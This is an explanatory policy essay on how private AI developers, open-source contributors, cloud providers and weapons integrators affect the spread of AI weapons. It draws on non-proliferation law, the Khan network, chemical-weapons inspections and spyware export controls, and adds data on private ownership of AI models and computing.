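# Companies, Open-Source Developers and Cloud Providers in the Spread of AI Weapons

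## What proliferation means, and what an AI weapon is made of

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make one, to actors that did not have it. Diplomats and scholars developed the idea for nuclear weapons, and they have mostly studied which governments might obtain the bomb and which others could stop them. Artificial intelligence (AI) with military uses also spreads through private actors, meaning people, firms or communities that are not part of a government. Private firms build much of it, companies and volunteers publish some of it for anyone to download, and a good deal of it runs on rented computers. The decisions of these private actors therefore affect who obtains an AI weapon.

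### Proliferation, diffusion and arms races

In its classic sense, proliferation refers only to nations. Wellerstein's encyclopedia entry, *Proliferation, Nuclear*, applies the term to nations that acquire nuclear weapons technology they previously lacked, and counts at least eight states that acquired and tested the weapon between 1945 and 2006. Other definitions are wider. *Proliferation*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, refers to "actors" instead of nations and includes things useful for producing a weapon. The wider sense suits AI better because a company can supply the capability and an armed group can receive it.

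Diffusion is the spread of any technology to new users, dangerous or not. A language model diffuses, but does not proliferate, when a hospital starts to use it. The line is harder to draw for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, because the same download may be diffusion for one user and proliferation for the next. Writers on AI often blur the distinction. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* defines proliferation as the rapid spread of advanced models, through free access, leaks or theft, that leads to misuse. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation, uses the word for a trend towards smaller, more decentralised models that are harder for regulators to see. On the plainer definition, a model proliferates only when someone gains a weapon, or a means to one, that they lacked before.

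Access is also only the first step, and a government can hold the blueprints for years without producing a weapon. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, uses "diffusion" more narrowly, for the first of four stages, when new users gain access to a technology. They then have to put it into production or wide use (adoption) and change their existing systems to incorporate it (integration), while other states try to contain or reverse the result (stabilization).

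An arms race, by contrast, is growth in the arsenals of those who are already armed. When two nuclear powers each add a thousand warheads, no new actor has the bomb. Specialists sometimes call this growth "vertical" proliferation and the spread to new holders "horizontal" proliferation. The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* treats the two separately. Articles I and II deal with the spread of the weapon, and Article VI commits the parties to negotiate an end to the arms race. The same distinction applies to AI. Two armies that already fly autonomous drones and buy better ones are in an arms race, while a militia obtaining its first is a case of proliferation.

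### How the treaties and export-control groups work

Under the NPT, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to hand one to "any recipient whatsoever", and all other parties promise not to receive or make one. States without the bomb also accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The biological and chemical weapons treaties require every party to give up the weapons. The biological treaty has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It has no verification regime, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out in a comparison of arms control with AI governance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, inspectors visit declared facilities, including private plants.

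States make these promises, and national law applies them to firms. Article VII of the chemical treaty, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures*, requires each state to prohibit people and companies ("natural and legal persons") from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal law. A chemical company that breaks the rules can be prosecuted in its own country's courts. Each state must also name a National Authority as its point of contact. The OPCW, which oversees the convention, says this can be one or two people in an existing ministry if the country has little chemical industry.

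Most trade in the ingredients of weapons is lawful, however, and four groups of supplier states coordinate how their governments license it:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, deals with nuclear equipment, materials and technology.
- The Australia Group (1985) deals with exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers missiles and uncrewed aircraft that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
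- The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) covers conventional arms and related dual-use items.

The members of each group agree by consensus on lists of items to control. The lists are not legally binding, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual use export controls* explains, and each government implements them itself. A firm that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence. The need for consensus makes the lists slow to change. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote in June 2026 that Russia has been using its membership of three of the groups to veto new entries, and that the US Commerce Department had reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter on 2025, reports that a growing number of states have responded to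 such deadlock by adopting on their own the controls that Wassenaar members discussed but could not agree on. A firm may therefore be allowed to ship a new kind of item from one country but not from another.

### Three things called AI weapons

People use the phrase "AI weapon" for weapons that find or select their own targets, for military software that recommends targets to a human, and for general models that could help someone carry out a cyber, chemical or biological attack.

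Diplomats have come closest to defining the weapons that select targets. A group of government experts has worked on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcript. A June draft characterized such a system as one or more weapons combined with technology that can recognise, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained in another United Nations transcript that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. The characterization covers a weapon if the personnel planning an attack name only a category of target, such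 as enemy radars, and the system determines which ones to hit, but not if they have already picked out the particular formation it strikes.

Such weapons are in service. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes two Israeli examples in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). IAI's Harpy can circle over an area without prior intelligence on target locations, compare the radar emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures, and dive on a radar that matches. Rafael's SPICE-250 learns the features of target types before a strike and compares them with what its seeker detects.

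Decision-support software informs a targeting decision that a human then makes. Sari distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon by whether a human selects the target. By that test, a program that proposes hundreds of buildings for attack is not an autonomous weapon, no matter how briefly an officer looks at each one.

General models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are even further from being weapons in the ordinary sense, but they are included here because they might help someone cause harm. In July 2024, Kembery named help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as possible harms, and the Centre for Future Generations reported that experts expected future models to be capable of both. These were forecasts, and neither was based on a recorded attack.

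The case for control differs among the three. An autonomous weapon is military equipment, so few civilians lose anything when a government refuses to license its export. But much of the worry is about how any army would use it. The law of war requires an attacker to verify the specific target of an attack, and Sari argues that nobody can finish that check before launching a weapon that picks its own target. This is a reason to regulate every holder, and only partly a reason to keep newcomers out. There is also no legal line between permitted and forbidden holders, as there is under the NPT. In November 2026 the parties to the conventional-weapons treaty agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

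Decision-support software is harder to single out because much of it resembles the mapping, database and image-analysis tools that civilians use. Its danger depends heavily on who buys it and how carefully the buyer's officers use it. An export official can examine the buyer far more easily than the care its officers take.

The argument for limiting the spread of general models relies on older treaties. Almost every state has renounced biological weapons, so a model that helped someone build one would be a means to a banned weapon. But most people who use the same model use it for lawful purposes. Kembery warns that over-regulation could concentrate power in a few hands, and the Centre for Future Generations would restrict only high-risk models. Those models are hard to identify in time because some abilities are discovered only after release.

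### The parts of an AI capability

Writers on AI policy often divide the inputs to a model into data, algorithms and computing power. A working weapon needs more than these three, and its parts differ greatly in how easily they spread.

| Part | What it is | What another copy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training; with enough computing power, whoever has them can run the model | Almost nothing |
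| Code | Programs that train the model, run it or connect it to other equipment | Almost nothing |
| Data | Text, images or sensor signatures for training and matching | Almost nothing, once someone has collected them |
| Chips | Specialised processors | The price of another chip, from one of few suppliers |
| Computing time | Hours of work on those chips, owned or rented | Every user pays again |
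| Skilled people | Those who can train, adapt and test the system | Years of training and practice |
| Other hardware | Sensors, aircraft and munitions, or laboratory equipment | Someone has to build or buy each item |

Weights, code and data are files, so copying a leading model costs almost nothing, even though training one is very expensive. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of LLaMA, its language model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Nobody can recall such files once strangers have stored them offline. Some developers accept this and publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, even if the code or training data stay private. Others offer only hosted access, which lets customers use the model over the internet while the company keeps the weights.

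Hosted access keeps a model's weights private, but others can still copy some of its abilities by training another model on its output, a technique called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent under $600 to make a model called Alpaca by training LLaMA further on text from an OpenAI model. They took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it stayed on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

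Chips are the reason so many proposals for AI control look to the nuclear precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on this precedent and noted that critics often object that the two fields differ. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that advanced chips and nuclear material are both dual-use, need heavy investment, come in countable quantities and pass through a concentrated supply chain. It adds that border guards can detect nuclear material because it is radioactive, whereas chips emit no radiation. Kembery nevertheless counts regulators' ability to detect computing power among its advantages. The two views are compatible because a data centre large enough to train a leading model is hard to hide, even though a smuggled crate of chips is not.

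The amount of computing that a given ability requires also keeps falling. Kembery cites an estimate that language models double in efficiency every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. If efficiency doubled every 8.4 months for five years, a developer could match an existing model with about 1/140 of the original computing. If it doubled every 13 months, the developer would need about 1/25. Control over chips is therefore most effective for the newest abilities and becomes less effective as they age.

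Skill spreads slowest. Montgomery stresses tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot write down. His main example is A.Q. Khan, who took centrifuge plans from the European enrichment consortium Urenco to Pakistan. The plans were incomplete and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or tolerances, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. By one estimate, Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed a simpler type themselves took an average of two. Montgomery expects similar barriers to limit how much AI contributes to nuclear proliferation.

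That lesson carries over to AI weapons only in part. Unlike a blueprint, trained weights are a finished product, and they run on any adequate computer. Getting a model's advice on an attack takes little skill, though carrying out the attack may still take a laboratory and experience. A force that wants a drone to find its own targets has to fit the software to a camera, an airframe and a warhead, then test the whole system. Montgomery's barriers should be much more effective in that case.

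### Who holds the parts

A *model developer* trains a model and is the first to hold its weights. An *open-source contributor* writes or improves code, data or models that anyone may use, often without knowing who uses them. A *hosting platform* stores and distributes models or code made by others, and a *compute provider* rents out the computing power to train or run them. A *weapons integrator* joins software to sensors, vehicles and munitions, as IAI did for Harpy. Any of these is a supplier when its product, published work or service adds to someone else's AI capability. The *recipient* is the state, group or person that gains the capability.

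One organisation can hold several of these roles. Microsoft trains its own Phi models, rents out computing power through its Azure cloud and owns the code-sharing site GitHub. The Stanford team received LLaMA's weights from Meta, then became a supplier itself by publishing instructions that anyone could follow. A law that places duties only on model developers would cover Microsoft's work on Phi but not Azure or GitHub.

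## Non-state actors in non-proliferation law before AI

Non-proliferation law has covered private suppliers for decades, though critics often say it deals only with governments. Its treaties bind only states, but the Chemical Weapons Convention requires those states to pass criminal laws that also apply to companies. In 2004, the UN Security Council required every country to pass similar laws for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

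### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, under the chapter of the UN Charter that lets it bind all member states. According to Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005), the text began as a broader counter-proliferation initiative and became a code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* (March 2026), the British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan called the resolution the only universal and legally binding instrument of its kind.

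The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* forbids states to support any non-state actor that seeks nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. States must also pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transferring or using such weapons, and those laws must cover accomplices and financiers. In addition, states must account for and guard sensitive materials, police their borders against smugglers and brokers, and control exports and trans-shipments, with checks on the end user and penalties for violators.

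The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. A person's status therefore depends on whether a state has authorised the activity, regardless of who employs them. A scientist in a government laboratory is not a non-state actor while he enriches uranium on his government's orders, but he becomes one if he sells the equipment abroad without its authority.

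By the same test, a firm that trades lawfully falls outside the definition. A company that exports a controlled pump under licence has its government's authority for that sale. If the pump is on no list and needs no licence, it is less clear that the company has this authority, because the government has merely not objected. The practical result is much the same, because the resolution's prohibitions on non-state actors concern the weapons themselves, and the honest sale of a pump is not an attempt to acquire a weapon. The resolution affects such a firm only through the export controls that its government must maintain, which apply to anyone who ships a listed item. "Non-state actor" is therefore a poor synonym for "private company", although writers on AI often use it that way.

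The resolution also covers a narrow range of weapons. It counts uncrewed vehicles as means of delivery only if they were specially designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so it does not cover a drone that finds its own targets and carries ordinary explosives.

The Council "decides" that states must pass the laws but only "calls upon" them to report their progress to a committee, so reporting is voluntary. The Council created the committee for two years and most recently extended its mandate in 2022, for another ten. By October 2025, 185 states had filed at least one report, eight had never filed one, and 39 had submitted voluntary action plans (1540 Committee, 2025).

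Those reporting figures are good, but a state may report measures it only intends to take, and the resolution provides for no inspectors to check. Legislation is a harder test. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) records that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, have enacted export-control legislation, which leaves five that had not done so almost 22 years after the Council made such controls compulsory. Security Council Report (2026), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, noted in March that only six of the committee's nine expert posts were filled and that the Council had yet to allocate the committee's chair. The committee must complete its next comprehensive review before December 2027.

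Much of the daily work falls to firms. In March 2026 the committee's experts and UN staff met the head of trade law at DHL, the German logistics group, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories. According to UNODA's summary of the company's account, DHL screens shipments, customers and vendors, checks them against UN, US and EU sanctions lists, and discloses possible violations to the authorities. A carrier of that size may have better systems than some of the governments whose rules it follows, but its checks depend on a name being on a list or a shipment looking suspicious.

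### The Khan network

A case that came to light six months before the vote shows how little a supplier may need to know. Pakistan admitted in early 2004 that A.Q. Khan, who had brought European centrifuge plans to the country, later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and a plant needs a great many of them. The Taipei Times (2004) described one parts supplier as a nondescript factory on the outskirts of Kuala Lumpur.

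The Malaysian Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes how the order got there. Khan's middleman was B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioning to his laboratory. Tahir told the police that in 1994 or 1995 he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran for about $3 million in cash. Libya approached Khan in 1997. In 2001 Tahir offered a contract, supposedly for oil and gas components, to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a machine shop with about 30 permanent staff.

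Tahir also recommended a technical consultant, the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner, who joined SCOPE in April 2002 and set up its machines. The Singapore subsidiary of a German company, Bikar Metal, supplied 300 tonnes of aluminium. SCOPE machined the metal into components and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four consignments, the last in August 2003. The whole order was worth about 13 million ringgit.

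On 4 October 2003, authorities examined a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, at the Italian port of Taranto. They removed five containers bound for Libya that held about 25,000 centrifuge parts, according to the Taipei Times (2008). The wooden boxes still had SCOPE's logo on them. The police inventory includes 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings, which suggests that Libya was planning for at least that many centrifuges.

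The project's suppliers knew very different amounts about it. Tahir had sat in on Khan's meetings with the Libyans. Some of the European middlemen had worked with Khan since the 1980s, and the police believed they knew the parts could be for centrifuges. Tahir alleged that Tinner's father Friedrich, also an engineer, had prepared some centrifuge components and obtained others from several European companies. He also alleged that a British businessman had designed a workshop where Libya could make the parts it could not buy. Much of this account relies on Tahir's claims, and he had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. Prosecutions followed in several countries.

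There is better evidence of Urs Tinner's behaviour at the factory, because SCOPE's staff saw it. He took back his drawings whenever a component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and erased the copies on the company's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his personnel file.

SCOPE admitted making the components but denied knowing their final destination, Dawn reported, and its workers told reporters they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The police accepted this, though their verdict needs some caution because the prime minister's son had a stake in SCOPE's parent company. But the parts were ordinary enough to make the story plausible. Malaysia's atomic licensing board studied photographs of them and concluded that they "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". The board was also a government body,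 but its conclusion is easy to believe of a flange or a clamp holder seen on its own. Tinner's habits should perhaps have worried somebody, but his colleagues took them for commercial secrecy, which is common in engineering.

Bikar Metal was one step further back in the supply chain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes a delivery note for an aluminium tube 212 millimetres across and 2.3 metres long. SCOPE made two outer casings for the P2, the more advanced of Khan's centrifuges, from a tube of that size. A tube's size is not enough to establish its purpose, and the police said the metal was not a controlled item.

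Malaysia did not control the finished parts either. Its atomic energy law did not cover them, and it had not signed the additional agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that deals with specialised nuclear equipment. The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law and pointed out that most of the network came from European countries with stricter rules. By the police's account, SCOPE was a lawful business, so it fell outside the definition of a non-state actor that the Security Council adopted ten weeks later.

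The resolution's export-control paragraph addresses several of the gaps that Tahir used, including brokering, trans-shipment through third countries and the identity of the end user. Malaysia passed a Strategic Trade Act in 2010. It is unclear how much such rules would have helped in 2002. A licensing officer could have asked SCOPE who wanted the parts, but SCOPE would have named a trading company in Dubai, because it believed the parts were for that company. Reportedly, only Tahir and Tinner knew that the parts would go on to Libya.

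### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches further into private business than any other non-proliferation treaty because it applies even to companies not suspected of wrongdoing. Plants that handle certain chemicals must report their activities each year. In Britain, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, companies, universities and individuals who work with particular toxic chemicals must by law supply this information and admit inspectors, and anyone who wants to make or hold the most toxic ones needs a licence.

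The government then sends a national declaration to the OPCW within 90 days after the end of the year. The OPCW (2026) lists 66 states with declarable activities that met the deadline of 31 March 2026, down from 69 the year before. Six other states confirmed on time that they had nothing to declare.

Inspectors visit a selection of the plants. They compare each site with its declaration and check that nobody is making chemicals on Schedule 1, the convention's list of warfare agents and their closest precursors. The national authority receives notice of each inspection and arranges it, so even for inspections the OPCW reaches the firm through its government. The table lists the minimum notice for each type of plant, as given by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, alongside inspection counts from the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025) and its *Opening Statement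 by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of plant | What it handles | Minimum notice | Inspections, 2024 | Inspections, 2025 | Inspector-days per visit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and their closest precursors | 24 hours | 11 | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use | 48 hours | 42 | 49 | 18 |
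| Schedule 3 | Chemicals made in bulk that can also serve as weapons or precursors | 120 hours | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Other | Other organic chemicals, above a set quantity | 120 hours | 137 | 130 | 8 |
| All | | | 200 | 200 | 11 |

Inspectors put more effort into visits where the chemicals are more dangerous, but most visits go to ordinary plants because there are so many of them. In the early 2010s, states had declared 5,382 industrial facilities and plant sites in 80 countries. At 200 inspections a year, the OPCW would need about 27 years to visit each of them once. Some declared sites are too small to qualify for inspection, and the most dangerous ones are inspected much more often than this average suggests, but inspections of a typical factory are still rare.

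The organisation plans 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Its director-general warned in March 2026 that it might not complete all 210 because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several member states.

A manufacturer cannot avoid the convention's ban by choosing a chemical that is on none of its schedules. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone uses it to kill or harm people through its toxicity. The director-general reminded members of this after five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that laboratories can also synthesise. The schedules determine which plants must accept inspections, but because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose, it covers new chemicals better than a list would.

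Biotechnology companies have no equivalent regime, partly because firms' commercial interests can influence the rules. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which reviews security agreements for lessons about AI, notes that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the biological weapons treaty because it was concerned about proprietary information.

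### Commercial spyware

Spyware companies are closer to AI developers than SCOPE was, because they invent the capability they sell. The best known is NSO Group, an Israeli firm whose Pegasus program takes over a phone, copies its messages and can switch on its microphone. NSO sells to government agencies under export licences from Israel's defence ministry. It also requires customers to promise to use Pegasus only against crime and terrorism, and says it has cut off some that broke that promise. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used NSO's software to try to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights campaigner in the United Arab Emirates. Researchers have since found Pegasus on the phones of journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians in many countries.

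Resolution 1540 would not help here even if it covered spyware. The seller holds a licence and the buyer is a state, so neither is a non-state actor as the Security Council defines the term.

Export-control officials tried to regulate the spyware trade in December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software" to its list of dual-use items. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver and operate spyware, and the technology for developing it. The drafters left out the spyware itself because otherwise the owner of an infected phone would have become an exporter by carrying the phone across a border.

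Security researchers objected that this second part described their own work. To prove that a program has a flaw, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the code to the program's maker, who may be in another country. An attacker can use the same code. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, companies and researchers warned that they might need a licence to report a flaw abroad, or even to discuss one with a foreign colleague in the same office. The department withdrew the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The US rule took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

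The researchers were right about the drafting, and the exemptions addressed much of their complaint. The controls have a more basic weakness because they restrain a company only if its government is willing to refuse it a licence. Italy withdrew the general export authorisation of the spyware firm Hacking Team in 2016. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, kept licensing exports of Pegasus.

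Other governments and companies therefore acted against NSO directly. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it. WhatsApp had sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp's lawyers argued that NSO was an operator of the attacks as well as a vendor, because a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's own system carried out the rest of the attack. A US judge found NSO liable in December 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $4 million. The judge also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

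In February 2024, Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic forum where governments, technology companies, researchers and civil-society groups discuss the market in hacking tools. The process accepts that some uses of these tools are legitimate. In April 2025, more than twenty governments endorsed a code of practice on how states should regulate, buy and use them. The code is voluntary, and Israel was not among its first supporters, but it is unusual in treating governments as customers whose purchases sustain the industry. Export control treats them only as the authorities that license sales.

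### Where the older rules stop

Apart from the measures against spyware, these regimes treat a firm mainly as a channel through which something dangerous might pass, and they make its government responsible for policing it. Officials who examine a firm like SCOPE or DHL want to know what the goods are, where they are going and who will use them. Chemical manufacturers create the dangerous substance themselves, but they have little say over what they may make or for what purpose, because the convention already settles both.

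The developer of a new AI model decides what to train it to do, whether to publish the weights and which customers to refuse, often before any government has written a rule that applies. Spyware is the nearest precedent, and it is discouraging because governments took years to agree on a definition even though they were dealing with a few identifiable companies and a product with few innocent uses.

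Non-proliferation law is even harder to apply to volunteer open-source developers. Resolution 1540 would cover a programmer who knowingly helped a terrorist group build a chemical weapon, and it calls on states to inform "industry and the public" of their obligations. But export licensing is designed for an exporter and a recipient, and someone who posts code for anyone to download has no customer to screen. The Wassenaar lists also generally exempt software and technology already in the public domain.

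Services raise a similar difficulty. The resolution mentions only services that accompany the export of a sensitive item, such as finance and transport. It has no clear place for a service that replaces the export, as when a customer abroad uses a program that stays on the supplier's computers. Officials know about the problem. Transfers of intangible technology were on the agenda when export-control officials from 29 countries met in Tokyo in February 2026. A month later, UNODA reports, participants at a forum for government and business in Manila discussed how AI, semiconductors and biotechnology cross borders by tangible and intangible means.

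## The argument for looking beyond states

The case for including private actors in an analysis of proliferation, alongside states, has four premises:

1. Private parties create and hold much of the capability.
2. Even if state policy stays the same, these parties' decisions change who obtains it.
3. Governments do not fully direct those decisions in advance.
4. An analysis of spread should include everyone who makes such decisions, meaning ones that affect who obtains the capability and that no government has already settled.

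If all four claims are true, an analysis of AI weapons that considers only states is incomplete. Good figures exist on how much private parties hold, but whether one company's refusal makes any difference is much more open to dispute, because a competitor may be willing to sell.

### Who builds and owns the capability

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models that the research group Epoch AI recorded for 2025, or 92 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities built one on their own and five with companies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba 11. Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the list doesn't cover every model. It also can't include models that governments have kept secret, though there would have to be a great many of these to lower the companies' share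 substantially.

More recently, companies have overtaken governments and universities as the main owners of AI supercomputing capacity. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was the US Department of Energy's Summit, which cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which cost an estimated $7 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts companies' share of total performance at less than 40 percent in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. Epoch AI calculates that public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold.

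These estimates rely on a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing, and the true private share may be even higher because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Owners and users are often different. Governments can rent these machines, and according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies.

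Companies also spend far more on AI than armed forces do. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group, cites a forecast that the world's militaries will together spend $38.8 billion on AI in 2028. The two figures measure different things, since most of the trillion pays for data centres that serve civilians, but armies can later buy or rent what was built for civilians.

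"Private" is a loose description of some of these firms. Quartz, citing the Stanford figures, reported $285.9 billion in private AI investment in American companies and $12.4 billion in China. But Chinese state funds have also put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. The argument for looking beyond states is also weaker for weapons that select their own targets, because the Israeli government has long owned IAI, which makes Harpy, and Rafael, which makes SPICE-250. The argument is strongest for general models and the decision-support software that armies build on them.

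Private firms held nuclear technology too, but governments controlled it first. DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, and Union Carbide ran an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. Both worked to government orders in plants the government paid for and owned. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear material a US government monopoly, and Congress did not let companies own reactors until 1954. By the time General Electric and Westinghouse were selling reactors commercially, officials had decided what was secret and who needed a licence.

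AI companies grew by selling to the public, and the armed forces came to them afterwards. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through Palantir's Maven Smart System. In *Non-State Entities and National Security*, the lawyer David Kris (2026) sees the same reversal across security technology. Government played a key role in developing microelectronics, radar, satellite navigation and the internet, but companies now often lead in cloud computing, advanced chips and autonomous systems. He adds that companies hold more of the useful data and employ many of the leading experts.

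### From access to a working capability

Access to a technology is only the first of Montgomery's four stages, and some armed forces get much further than others. The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why, and applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. The financial factors include the unit cost of the hardware and whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational factors are how far a force must change what it regards as its main task, and whether the change threatens an elite such as an air force's fighter pilots.

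Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first wanted it mainly to launch spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Most of Europe's armies had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia's was the first to combine them to move forces quickly. *Engines of power*, a study of electricity and AI as military technologies, notes that Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in 1904 but lacked the electrical industry to make full use of electrification.

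Even the US military, the best-supplied customer for military AI, faces the same difficulty. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks that the Pentagon must overcome. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the US Army War College, describes the American gap as institutional rather than technological.

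So private firms' share of the world's notable AI models overstates how much military power they hold or can hand over. But Horowitz's theory also predicts that technologies with commercial uses spread faster than purely military ones. For example, merchants who wanted to ship goods quickly paid for dense railway networks around the world, so no army could keep an advantage in railways for long. In 2018 Horowitz left open whether military AI would draw on commercial products or on specialised defence research, which is harder to copy. Central Command's use of Claude is evidence for the commercial route, at least in software that helps people plan and choose targets.

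Horowitz has since put more weight on how easily some weapons spread. In *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview he gave after leaving a senior Pentagon post, he described an era of "precise mass". AI, 50-year-old precision-guidance technology and commercial manufacturing have together brought precise weapons within reach of almost any country. Cheap drones are therefore easier to adopt than aircraft carriers, though an army may still need to reorganise to use thousands of drones well.

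Companies increasingly sell help with adoption as well. Kris describes a shift from selling equipment to providing ongoing services, and cites Palantir and Anduril, which are working towards a nearly complete set of national-security capabilities. The Belfer Center points out that smaller states that could not afford to train a model can license one. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain who writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that the shortage is now of engineers who can adapt a generally available model to a particular military problem, and that private employers offer them six- and seven-figure salaries. If adoption is the main obstacle, a weapons integrator may do more to spread a working capability than the model's developer.

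### How much difference a refusal makes

Private decisions most obviously change who obtains a capability when a company publishes something. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot was planning to release the weights of its Kimi model, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The leading American models it competed with could not be downloaded. Moonshot's choice meant that a government no American company would serve could still expect to get a strong model.

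Refusals are harder to assess because the customer may go elsewhere. Google decided in 2018 not to continue helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Palantir took over the project, and Google later reversed its decision. Competitors can also catch up quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested two new American models in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If one company had refused a customer that the other was willing to accept, the refusal would have made almost no difference.

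In many cases, then, a refusal causes a delay, and its length is the time until the next willing supplier offers something as good:

*delay = date of the earliest willing substitute − date on which the refusing company could have supplied the customer*

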